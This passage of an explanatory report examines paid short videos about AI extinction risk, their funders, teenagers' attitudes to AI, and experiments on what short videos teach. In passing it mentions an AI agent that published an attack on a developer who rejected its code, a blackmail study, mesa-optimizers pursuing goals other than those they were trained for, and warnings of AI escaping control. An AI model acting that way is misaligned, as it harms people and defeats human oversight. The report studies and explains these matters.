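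These statements answer "how" only in outline, so Hamiel could fairly ask for more detail. His claim that there is no evidence of self-improvement is harder to defend. NPR reported that the companies hadn't fully automated their research but were on their way, and Hubinger said the process was moving faster than Anthropic had expected. This is evidence about the speed of AI research, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems would want to harm anyone.

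### Brevity or the messenger

Leike's and Sharma's announcements were also short, and Sharma also had a television clip, Good Morning America's *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026). Brevity may have been necessary for Coxon to get 169 million views, but it can't explain why the others didn't.

Coxon's rank can't explain it either. He had been at Anthropic for a few months and didn't work on alignment, while Leike and Sharma had both held senior safety jobs. 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had warned Cooper about self-improving AI in June. That warning isn't in Lichtenberg's list of earlier ones.

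If position mattered, it was mainly Hubinger's. He ran the team responsible for the problem and still worked there, so readers could not dismiss the warning as one unhappy employee's opinion. But in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development, and it did not attract comparable attention. The signatories also had standing and could point to recent incidents, but "deliberately pacing" is a much milder phrase than "kill all humans". The warning's bluntness probably mattered more than its brevity, and Hubinger's standing made the blunt wording credible. There are too few cases to tell how much the summer's incidents added to the reaction.

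The six captions differ on when the danger will come, and four leave out the condition, the remedy or both. All six identify Coxon as a former Anthropic employee, but none mentions that he had been there for only a few months.

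## Creators paid to make short videos about AI

Jacob Coxon denied coordinating his warning with any outside group, but many people who make videos about AI do work with such groups, and some live on the groups' money. Nonprofits worried about human extinction have covered creators' rent, funded their channels and sponsored individual videos. Political groups allied with the AI industry have also paid creators, mostly to argue against regulation, and have been much less open about it.

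### The Frame Fellowship

Akshyae Singh, a recent UCLA graduate, founded the Frame Fellowship with Austin Chen of Manifund, who had helped devise the viewer-minute formula. Its first cohort spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. An advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources, plus sessions with established YouTubers such as Robert Miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in return, 60% of what the fellows posted during those weeks had to be about AI's impact on society.

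Videos about either workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe satisfied the rule, so a fellow could comply without mentioning extinction. The other 40% could be about anything, which presumably helped fellows who had built their audiences on romance novels or climate change.

Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces, with an estimated 7 million views. Each fellow averaged about three pieces a week, and each piece averaged about 27,000 views. Trazzi, one of the fellows, had reported 5 million views for his own clips in four weeks of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because Trazzi had a lucky hit that month and Singh's total includes long YouTube videos, where a view usually lasts longer. Singh doesn't say how many of the views went to videos about catastrophe.

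Singh says that 60% of the fellows went on to get funding, contracts or partnerships with groups such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. One of them, Mateus De Sousa, had 1,500 followers when he started the fellowship. Seismic then hired him to work on content strategy, and FLI agreed to fund his own videos for a year.

A second cohort of 14 fellows ran for ten weeks from September 2026. Mozie, a company that helped to recruit them, says the stipend was $10,000 plus housing and food. Only two of the 14 descriptions in *Meet the Fellows* mention short-form work. The rest are mostly about interview series, shows, investigations and long explainers. Six fellows were to work with organisations such as the Center for AI Safety.

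### Grants from FLI, sponsorships from ControlAI

FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, began its media accelerator in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The programme's page, Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, gives examples of what it might fund, including a TikTok account for daily AI news, a short series about jobs on an existing educational account, podcasts, newsletters and YouTube explainers. Applicants propose their own ideas, but since September 2026 FLI has given priority to the race to replace people, harmful incidents, and loss of control over advanced systems.

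ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has a narrower aim. Its *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing such systems and asks visitors to take action. The group prefers to reach people through other creators, whose audiences are much larger than its own. All the videos on its YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

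These successes were on YouTube, though, so they are weak evidence of what a paid minute on TikTok achieves. Safety groups have approached some TikTok creators, including Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on using AI as @askcatgpt. Nobody seems to have published how many sponsored TikToks or Reels resulted, or what they cost.

### From "mesa-optimizers" to "we might all die"

The first Frame cohort finished with an event in Berkeley. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the research group Palisade, advised the audience there on wording. He said that ordinary people don't talk about recursive self-improvement or "mesa-optimizers", and that "those words don't mean anything to them". He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that people asked him to go on when he said "I think we might all die".

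A mesa-optimizer is a system, produced by training, that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Ladish is surely right that the word is useless in a clip, but the idea is one of the main reasons for Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. "I think we might all die" contains the conclusion and none of the premises. That hardly matters in a bar, where the stranger asks a question and Ladish answers it, but someone watching a clip can't ask.

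The idea loses little when put in plain language: "When you train an AI to score well on a test, it can end up pursuing some other goal that happened to earn good scores." A creator could say that in ten seconds, straight after Ladish's line.

Drew Spartz, whose retitled "murder" video had done so well, told the same audience that he was moving from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI might take over. He said stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories can also explain how people would lose control, a step that Hamiel accused people like Coxon of skipping. But viewers may remember one detailed scenario as a forecast.

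Janet Oganah posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about work and jobs. She was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London. About 70% of her audience are women, and she has viewers in East Africa, Britain, the United States and the African diaspora. She thinks many people are starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way" from the people in the room. In Seismic's research, the public ranked existential risk below job losses, which suggests that her viewers care more about the subject she chose. But they may learn a lot about AI from her without hearing that some people fear it could cause human extinction.

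### Three titles

Singh's list of the fellows' work gives titles, which are also the first thing a viewer sees.

Veronica Hylak's "AI Just Retaliated Against a Developer" appears to be about the software maintainer who rejected an AI agent's code and then became the target of a "hit piece". If so, the title describes the event but adds a motive. It also leaves out the main uncertainty, since nobody knew who owned the agent or what instructions it had. "AI Agent Publishes Attack on Developer Who Rejected Its Code" is four words longer and doesn't claim a motive. Hylak mainly makes YouTube videos, so she may well have had time to explain the uncertainty later.

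Caitlin Yardley's "5 things we can do to push back against OpenAI's Pentagon deal" gives viewers something to do, which Forlini found missing from Coxon's warning. Yardley's subject is OpenAI's choice of customer, so a viewer could do all five things without learning why an AI system might seek power. A military contract is still a fair example of the incentives in Carlsmith's second premise.

Oganah's "AI companies can't race ahead without asking human questions" is also about the companies. It draws attention to the decisions where people could still step in, which the 14-second version of Carlsmith's argument left out. The title doesn't indicate what would go wrong if they didn't step in.

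### A request for fact-checkers

Caitlin Borke started more cautiously. In *Can TikToks communicate AI policy and risk?* (2025), she introduced @AICuriousGirl, a TikTok and Instagram channel she was launching with a six-month grant for changing careers. She wanted a tone of "skeptical optimism" and asked technical and policy experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes a week checking her one- to two-minute drafts for clarity, accuracy and storytelling. She posted her first two episodes for comment.

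This safeguard takes little time. A reviewer who knew the blackmail study could have spotted "totally neutral prompts" in Spartz's script in far less than 15 minutes. But the reader who replied to Borke didn't comment on the videos. Borke had also admitted in a footnote that "skeptical optimism" wasn't a good phrase, and the reader suggested 15 alternatives, including "Happy Worries".

She left misuse and misalignment for later episodes. That order makes sense for a course, but a recommendation feed doesn't show episodes in sequence. Some people will see only the first episode, and others will hear about misalignment without having seen the introduction.

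### Five thousand dollars for a TikTok

Leading the Future, the largest political fund on the industry's side, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, and it had about $51 million in hand. The $25 million it raised in the first quarter all came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Its offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the offshoot's goal as federal regulation in place of state laws.

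In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI had been paying influencers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a hostile press release, describes undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram and an effort to court "left-of-center" influencers through outside vendors. According to a summary of the WIRED report in Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who manufactures anxiety about AI, TikTok creators with mid-sized followings could earn $5,000 a video. The summary adds that they worked from a script in which safety regulation would make America lose the technology race, and that they were paid within days.

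Trazzi's clips cost $100 to $300 each, but he had to find his own viewers. Build American AI was paying for an audience that already trusted the speaker. FLI's planned monthly budget would pay for 20 videos like Build American AI's, at $5,000 each.

The scripted message and Coxon's both describe a race that nobody wants to lose, which is more or less Carlsmith's second premise. Coxon gives the race as the reason to slow down together, whereas in the script it is the reason not to slow down at all. The script, at least as Huxiu summarises it, contains nothing about whether the winner could control what it had built.

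A later investigation found a larger operation, mostly in text. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, traced their links through a tracking address he connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or other action. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one carried an advertising label and named Build American AI.

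The tracked links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved but weaker evidence of who hired it. The firm declined to comment. Model Republic has published its data, but it isn't a neutral party, because it belongs to The Midas Project, one of the groups that hosted a Frame fellow that autumn. Some of the influencers also posted Urban Legend links on Instagram and YouTube, but the campaign consisted mainly of posts on X, so it can't be added to a count of paid clips.

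### Whether viewers could tell

| Source of money | Payment | Who chose the words | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Fellowship | Living costs and a stipend | The creator, with 60% on AI and society | Singh's account mentions no rule |
| FLI accelerator | Grants | The creator, within FLI's priorities | Required |
| Build American AI | $5,000 a TikTok, according to Huxiu | The sponsor's script | None, according to The Tech Oversight Project |
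| Urban Legend's clients | Per click or action | Posts linking to a chosen article | Mostly none |

FLI has the clearest rule, but only asks creators to disclose support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". A line in a TikTok profile might satisfy that, but someone who comes across one clip in the feed would never see it.

Creators who hide a payment run little risk. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a California inquiry into undisclosed posts by influencers whom Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid. The regulator closed the inquiry without fines. Associated Press' *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (2026) reported in August that several states were debating penalties. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), an undercover test before the midterm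 elections, 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote candidates without revealing that they were paid. The test did not involve AI, but similar creators make paid videos about AI and face a similar temptation to hide the payment.

Campaign-finance records may not help either. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the Campaign Legal Center has accused American Mission and Think Big of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. Leading the Future largely finances both groups. If the accusation is right, nobody could find a paid TikTok creator by reading the filings, and a count like Free Systems' may include some paid clips, on either side, as ordinary opinion.

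### Manufactured opinion

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The charge deserves an answer, though he is poorly placed to make it, since Model Republic links some of the undisclosed campaigns to a group connected with him.

Huxiu makes this claim in more detail and against both camps. FLI's $8 million campaign Protect What's Human is best known for its advertisements. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, quotes a 60-second one about whether young Americans will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. According to Huxiu, a public relations firm also recruits creators for the campaign. The firm wants builders, teachers, parents and veterans, with any number of followers, and pays by the piece. Huxiu also found a Center for AI Safety job advertisement for someone to "build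 the amplifier network" of creators and clip-makers.

The safety groups' own language makes them easier to criticize. One of the new Frame fellows, who has directed campaigns for Nike, was to "build a grassroots movement of parents, workers, veterans", but a movement that starts with a funded advertising director isn't grassroots in the usual sense. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* called the whole field "attention arbitrage" and, apparently as a joke, linked the words "peak performance" to a page about influencer farms.

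The funders reply that they are informing people. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets much of its information from creators. Ben Cumming of FLI points to allies as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, a range of support that no single campaign could easily have invented. Surveys had already found that most Americans wanted rules for AI, so the campaigns can't have created that opinion. But fear of extinction came last in Seismic's research, and on that subject the campaigns are plainly trying to change what people think.

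A script makes it hard to know whether the speaker believes the words. That matters more than the attempt to change people's minds, which is ordinary politics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the firm had already chosen the papers she should cite and the fear she should show, and wouldn't name its client. She refused. Hers is the only account of the offer, and the offer can't be linked to any known group, but it suggests that anonymous payment for scripted messages isn't confined to the industry's side.

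Hank Green made a paid video for ControlAI, but in a statement published by The Philadelphia Inquirer he wrote, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", and added that he is a very optimistic person. He says he wants his viewers to hear a range of views, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down* notes that in *We've Lost Control of AI*, Green read out a well-known statement by experts on "the risk of extinction from AI" but dropped the word "extinction". Perhaps he was softening a claim he didn't share, but viewers heard a milder statement than the one the experts had signed.

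Critics disagree about whom the safety money serves. fromjason.xyz argues that the Center for AI Safety lobbies for outcomes that suit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The industry's super PACs say that safety groups hold American companies back and favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to the safety movement. Neither account fits ControlAI well, because the ban on superintelligence it seeks would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals. According to Huxiu, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational tie to the Leading the Future network and had given it no company money. The press release that called the network "OpenAI-funded" was therefore wrong about the company, but it was close to the truth, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the network's backers.

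Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects to the money on both sides. She says it has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to join or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

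## Teenagers who delete AI apps or expect AI to decide their future

A trend can also spread without a known sponsor. Prolific North's *My daughter deleted AI*, an article on a business news site in the north of England, describes a 13-year-old who had deleted AI from her phone. She said all her friends had done the same, and her parent, who wrote the article, traced this to a TikTok trend that set AI against animals. By contrast, many of the German pupils aged 15 to 18 in one study disliked what AI was doing to their lives but thought they could do nothing about it. Neither case involves the doom clips that people often say are frightening the young.

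### AI against polar bears

In these videos, creators ask "If you had to choose: AI vs animals" over a few seconds of the musical *Hamilton* that include the line "if you had to choose". They show polar bears, dogs or other animals and present AI as cold, industrial and unnecessary, so they rarely need to state the answer. According to Prolific North, many creators made or edited their videos with AI tools.

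The choice only makes sense if using AI harms animals, and the format leaves viewers to fill in that link. The most likely explanation takes about seven seconds to say: "Power for AI comes partly from burning fuel, which warms the planet and melts the polar bears' ice." Someone who heard that could ask how much of the warming comes from AI, or whether data centres could run on clean power, but a picture of a polar bear doesn't prompt either question. The explanation also doesn't work for dogs, which are in no danger from data centres.

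The trend contains none of Carlsmith's six premises, and nothing in it suggests a machine that people can't control. In a count like Free Systems', it would belong with complaints about energy or with general hostility to AI.

The girl's friends gave their own reasons. One said AI had been fun at first but "now it's just slop", and that people were ruining the planet to make silly videos of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Another disliked AI's writing because it makes everything sound too perfect and "that's not how anyone talks". The parent adds that teenagers associate AI with surveillance while adults associate it with productivity, but none of the teenagers in the article mentions surveillance.

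### Twenty-seven million posts with one sound

The parent argues that this is more than a family anecdote, because people had posted such videos over 27 million times. That number comes from TikTok's in-app data for the audio, which anyone can use in a video about something else. The line about having to choose suits almost any pair of things, so the total may include a great many unrelated videos, and it is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

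It also counts videos, not deleted apps. The only evidence of the deletions seems to be what a 13-year-old in Clitheroe, Lancashire, and her friends told her parent. The parent expected many of the teenagers to be using AI again "before the week is out".

Other protests in early 2026 are better documented, but they had different aims. The Daily Dot's *Real will always win* (2026) describes people of all ages who responded to a craze for AI-animated dancing babies by performing the dance themselves. In February, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to delete ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and switch to other chatbots, so anyone who followed its advice would still be using AI. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* calls the campaign a political and ethical protest, and Geo News (2026) lists political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its reasons.

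BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by more than 295% in March and discusses this alongside a deal with the US government. The overall figure doesn't separate out teenagers or people who moved to Claude.

The girl told her parent, "Everyone's deleted it." An Associated Press article about American teenagers, republished in Fortune (2025), includes the opposite claim: "Everyone uses AI for everything now." It opens with a 15-year-old in Kansas who asks ChatGPT about make-up colours and her sister's birthday party. Both statements may be true, because teenagers who say "everyone" often mean their friends.

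Surveys are a better guide to whether teenagers are giving up AI. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), which covers several countries, found that young people mainly use chatbots for learning and research. A growing share, particularly in Brazil, also use them for creative help, personal advice and social connection. These findings don't suggest that young people have given up AI, although a week of deletions in one town would barely show up in a survey like this.

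### Slop, style and the planet

The friend who said "Everything you see is slop" was exaggerating, but not wildly. Kapwing's figure of 59% came from 10,742 TikTok videos, all shown to new accounts, The Next Web reports. A teenager who has used TikTok for years sees a feed shaped by her habits, so her share could be much lower or higher. People also disagree about what counts as slop. *Memes > Doom* acknowledges that some call these videos "brainrot", but treats them as a new source of memes and stories.

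Deleting a chatbot doesn't reduce the AI slop in a TikTok feed, because other people make those videos and TikTok's software delivers them. The tests with software-run accounts suggest that skipping the videos would do more. MHS Trail's *The flood of ‘AI Slop’ in social media* (2026), apparently from a school newspaper, makes a similar point in its subheading, "Your scroll is a vote for the future of human creativity". The article accuses people of using AI to steal others' work for profit, but its own picture, a dancing cat under a complaint about AI slop, was made with Google's Gemini.

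The remark about the planet is harder to judge. Data centres use a small but growing share of the world's electricity, and joke videos account for only part of that, so Trump and Putin clips aren't ruining the planet by themselves. Still, each clip uses some electricity to make something the friend considers worthless, and the friend can object to that whatever the total. The complaint about style doesn't depend on statistics. If a girl's friends recognise and dislike AI's voice, she has a good reason not to use AI when she writes to them.

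### Twenty workshops in German schools

The German pupils had not deleted anything. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) call the pupils' mood "AI resignation", a feeling about the future that arises when young people find AI everywhere, keep hearing that it is inevitable, and come to believe they have little power to act. The term extends an older one, "digital resignation", which describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. The older term does not cover people who never cared about privacy.

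Most of the evidence is in an earlier German paper by the same three researchers, *KI-Resignation als Zukunftsgefühl* (2025). In 2024 and 2025 they held about twenty workshops for classes in years 10 to 12 in Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin. Most of the pupils lived in urban areas and attended academic secondary schools or the upper years of comprehensives. The workshops were lessons meant to get pupils thinking about social media, data protection and AI. Afterwards the researchers wrote down from memory the remarks and reactions that seemed significant, then looked for patterns without setting categories beforehand.

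This method can reveal feelings that no questionnaire would have asked about, but it can't show how common they are, as Siebold and colleagues point out. They also warn that the workshops may have produced or strengthened some of the statements. That is a serious possibility, because the lessons dealt with popular stories about AI risk, including extinction, and students who have just spent a morning on such stories will probably sound gloomier than usual.

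The 2026 article is less cautious, calling AI resignation "a pervasive sensibility among adolescents", a claim about frequency that the notes can't support. One quotation also changed between the two papers. In the 2025 version, "I want to be an architect later" is separate from "AI will surely soon be able to do all that too", which the researchers present as a recurring remark. In the 2026 version, a single 11th-grader says both in one sentence. The researchers may have gone back to fuller notes, but either way the words come from memory and are more safely read as the gist of what pupils said.

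### Architects, exams and "Chat"

The pupils thought AI might do the work they hoped to do, as the would-be architect feared, or be used to judge them. They believed that the internet keeps a record of everything, and that someone could miss out on a job "just because you once said something wrong". Some had started showing their good sides online, leaving traces that suggested fitness or teamwork, or putting on an act to trick the AI.

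The pupils also worried about what AI was doing to their minds. One girl said that when the teacher asks a question, she types it into "Chat", as the pupils call ChatGPT, and if the answer is too complicated, she tells it to talk like a tenth-grader. Another pupil said, "I think we're all just getting dumber", and a third asked why anyone should still learn things when everything is already known. Yet one wanted AI to mark exams because it would be fairer than a teacher. The pupils find AI useful, and its usefulness is part of what worries them.

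Many pupils said they watched TikTok in bed after waking up, scrolled through Reels while brushing their teeth and played Shorts on the bus to school. One had set a two-hour limit for TikTok but kept going over it. Pupils repeatedly said that leaving social media would shut them out.

The friends in Clitheroe didn't lose touch when they deleted AI, because they did it together and a chatbot wasn't where they met. A German pupil who gave up TikTok alone would lose much more. The Clitheroe friends also kept their social media. Siebold and colleagues count recommendation feeds as AI, so by their definition the friends deleted only the AI they could do without.

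Social media therefore matters in the study mainly as a habit. The researchers think that social media feeds and ChatGPT both give pupils the impression that AI can already do everything, and that this weakens their will to learn. But they report no pupil who mentioned a doom clip. They put much of the blame on technology companies' message that nobody can stop AI, so a hype clip might encourage this resignation at least as much as a doom clip. For example, a pupil who watches software design a house in thirty seconds can start to doubt a career in architecture even if the clip never mentions extinction.

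### Jobs, environment, thinking and extinction

Young people's "fear of AI" can mean several different worries. The table separates four of them. Its last column draws on older research that Siebold and colleagues cite.

| Fear | Friends in Clitheroe | German pupils | Older research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing jobs | Not mentioned | AI will soon do the work they hoped for | Finnish pupils' essays from 2022 mention job losses, alongside an easier life |
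| Damage to the environment | "We're ruining the planet" | Fear of the climate crisis, but not as a result of AI | In a 2021 international study, most people aged 16 to 25 were worried about climate change |
| Losing the ability to think | Only in the parent's words, as a "shortcut culture" | "We're all just getting dumber" | A 2024 study found that generative AI can harm learning |
| Human extinction | Not mentioned | A topic of the workshops, but no pupil is quoted on it | None |

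None of these sources measures what percentage of young people hold any of the four fears about AI. The Digital Wellness Lab's survey is recent and international, but it covers what teenagers do with chatbots. The large German surveys that Siebold and colleagues cite cover young people's general outlook. One of them, the SINUS youth study of 2024, found 14- to 17-year-olds more serious and more worried than ever, yet mostly positive about their own future.

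Other research has also found that young people are more pessimistic about the world's future than about their own. The would-be architect's remark stands out because it is about the pupil's own life. Many teenagers seem able to worry about war or the climate and still look forward to adulthood, but that may be harder when they are worried about the career they had planned.

Extinction came last among fears about AI in the Seismic Foundation's research on the general public, which is the closest thing to a ranking available. Teenagers may well be similar, but only a survey with a separate question about each fear could show this.

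### Whether doom clips reach and frighten the young

Critics of doom clips tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the clips are aimed at young people, that young people see them, and that the clips make young people anxious.

There is a little evidence that AI-risk clips are aimed at young people. Michaël Trazzi started his channel partly to reach them, though most of his viewers turned out to be over 25. The campaign Protect What's Human, by contrast, sought out parents and veterans as creators, which suggests that its intended audience is adults. The "AI vs animals" trend reached 13-year-olds, but it has no known organiser and isn't about extinction.

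Many teenagers have very probably seen a doom clip. The American Psychiatric Association's *Need a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots?* (2026) says that roughly one in five American teenagers are on TikTok and YouTube almost constantly. Existential risk made up only about 2% of the viewing in Free Systems' sample of AI videos, but someone who spends hours a day in a feed is likely to come across it eventually. That has become more likely since Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. If they watch a doom clip to the end, the software may well show them more. Nobody appears to have published how many such clips a typical teenager sees, so it could be one a year or one a day.

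The claim that the clips cause anxiety in young people has the weakest evidence. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report from 28 September, begins with Molly Kinder, a mother who was alarmed as she scrolled through posts in which AI insiders warned of extinction. But Kinder is an adult, and her children were at elementary school when she saw the posts. The anxious people who wrote to the journalist Kat Tenbarge that month could have been any age.

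There seems to be no published clinical account from that autumn of a child frightened by an extinction clip. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Is AI Dangerous for Children?* begins with other dangers of AI: children who rely on chatbots instead of people, companies that collect children's data, and deepfakes.

Children may have been frightened without any report appearing, because a ten-year-old may tell only a parent and clinicians can take years to publish. The 2021 study of climate change gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since many of its participants said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. But they were reacting to climate change as a whole, not to videos about it.

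Comparing teenagers who use the feeds a lot with those who use them little wouldn't show what effect doom clips have, because heavy use can itself cause problems. A German report cited by Siebold and colleagues found risky or addictive social media use in 25% of 10- to 17-year-olds in 2024, up from 11.4% in 2019. A researcher would have to show a doom clip to some teenagers and something else to others, as fear experiments do with adults. An ethics committee would have good reason to hesitate before approving a study that deliberately frightens children.

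### A harmful fear or a reasonable one

People who think such content harms the young have a good case even without a clinical study, partly because estimates of the risk are so uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

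An adult can take Hinton's remark into account when judging the number. A 13-year-old who hears the number in a clip that leaves out the remark has little to judge it by, and she can't vote or change jobs in response. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and carries real risks. But he thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse, and tells readers they needn't worry about dying in such a catastrophe by 2030.

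However, some of the people who issue these warnings are among those who know the technology best. Axios notes that influential figures in AI had been saying much the same as Evan Hubinger for years. A teenager is not irrational to worry about catastrophe if a Nobel laureate thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of it.

The worry about jobs is easier to defend, since nobody can promise an 11th-grader that the world will need as many architects in 2040 as it does now. The worry about thinking has some research behind it. Siebold and colleagues go further and call resignation "in many respects, even rational".

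These views conflict less than they appear to, because a fear can be justified and still keep a child awake at night. Giving up is harder to justify. It requires the further belief that nothing one does will make any difference, and the workshops offer little evidence for that beyond the pupils' own sense of it. Siebold and colleagues don't want pupils to accept that belief either. They kept hearing the question "What am I supposed to do about it?" and thought it expressed a wish for change as well as helplessness. They want schools to let pupils talk about these feelings together, and governments to give young people a say in how the technology develops.

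Other adults mainly want to calm fears about AI. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) urge parents and schools to help children feel at ease with the technology, though their article opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race". In an older letter, *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng asks people in the field to keep promoting a positive view of AI. Such a view is unlikely to comfort the would-be architect, who already believes AI will be very good at designing buildings.

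A truthful conversation can still ease some of the fear. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. The chatbot on a child's phone is therefore not about to end the world, and a frightened child probably needs to hear that first.

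## Experiments on what viewers learn from short videos

Reassurance may calm a frightened viewer, but fear might also make people think harder. Cao, Lee and Peng (2025) take up that idea in *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Their subtitle says short videos should transform adults' understanding of AI and harness fear for critical thinking. A subtitle isn't evidence that videos do either, and a clip could easily do one without the other. Other experiments, mostly on other subjects, provide evidence on each aim separately.

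### Correcting a false clip

In *How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?* (2023), Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues tested whether a debunking video can undo the effect of an earlier misleading one. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. Each of the 1,169 American participants got one of six topics, such as the false claims that aspartame causes cancer or that a simple test can tell left-brained people from right-brained ones.

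The researchers randomly assigned 395 people to watch a false TikTok video, 390 to watch the false video followed by a correction, and 384 to watch only the correction. Everyone then watched two more videos on the topic, one true and one false, and rated their credibility from 0 to 100. Finally, they rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 to 7.

People who saw the correction after the false video scored 0.34 points lower on that scale than people who saw only the false video. That is 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the correction would believe the claim less than the other about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the correction had no effect.

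The effect on later videos was weaker still. Viewers who had received a correction rated the true video 3.7 points higher than other viewers did, but rated the false one about the same. Their overall advantage in telling the two apart was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), though it just reached significance when the researchers excluded people who had failed attention checks.

Belief was also lower, by 0.23 points, in the group that saw only the correction than in the group that had just watched the false video. This comparison favors the correction because the correction group had never seen the false video. Without a third group that watched nothing relevant, we can't tell how much of the 0.23-point difference came from the correction.

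The result applies best to AI clips that contain a plain factual error. A correction that opened with "An AI tried to murder an employee" and then explained that the company and the victim were fictional would probably help a little. The claim that AI could cause extinction is harder to correct, because nobody can yet show whether it is true or false. The participants had also agreed to watch both videos back to back, which a feed doesn't guarantee. The experiment measured belief within minutes, so the effect may not have lasted.

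### Five days of political influencers

People usually see a creator more than once, so Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, had students at a large American public university watch clips every day. According to UTHealth Houston's *New Study Finds Viewing Political TikTok Influencers Can Increase Negative Emotional Affect*, 232 students took part over five days. They watched creators who favoured Republicans, favoured Democrats or avoided politics.

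Students who watched the political creators reported feeling more distressed, upset and afraid, though UTHealth Houston doesn't give the size of the change. Their political attitudes didn't seem to change.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds. If the three groups were equal, about 155 students watched political creators and 77 did not. By the standard formula, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the debunking videos. It could easily miss a smaller difference. Landgrave also told Campaigns and Elections, in *TikTok Isn’t Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests*, that he would like to run the experiment for several months or even a year. The registered trial *How social media creators shape mass politics* has a more suitable length. It encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five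 progressive creators for five months.

A much larger experiment did find that short videos persuaded viewers. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a realistic copy of TikTok and used it to show over 8,500 Americans a random sample of real TikTok videos. Foreign influencers who support China's government were strikingly effective at persuading them.

Both results may be right. American students have heard about Republicans and Democrats all their lives, but many have no settled view of China's political system, and unsettled opinions are easier to change. Opinions about AI risk are probably more like those about China, although less so since Coxon's warning. If so, a series of doom clips could change what people believe as well as make them feel worse.

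### PaperTok: accurate scripts and glittery butterflies

Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied both making and watching short videos in *PaperTok*. PaperTok is an AI system that turns an academic paper into a video of about 45 seconds. A researcher uploads the paper, chooses one of four opening lines with a matching script, and edits the text. AI models produce the pictures and voice.

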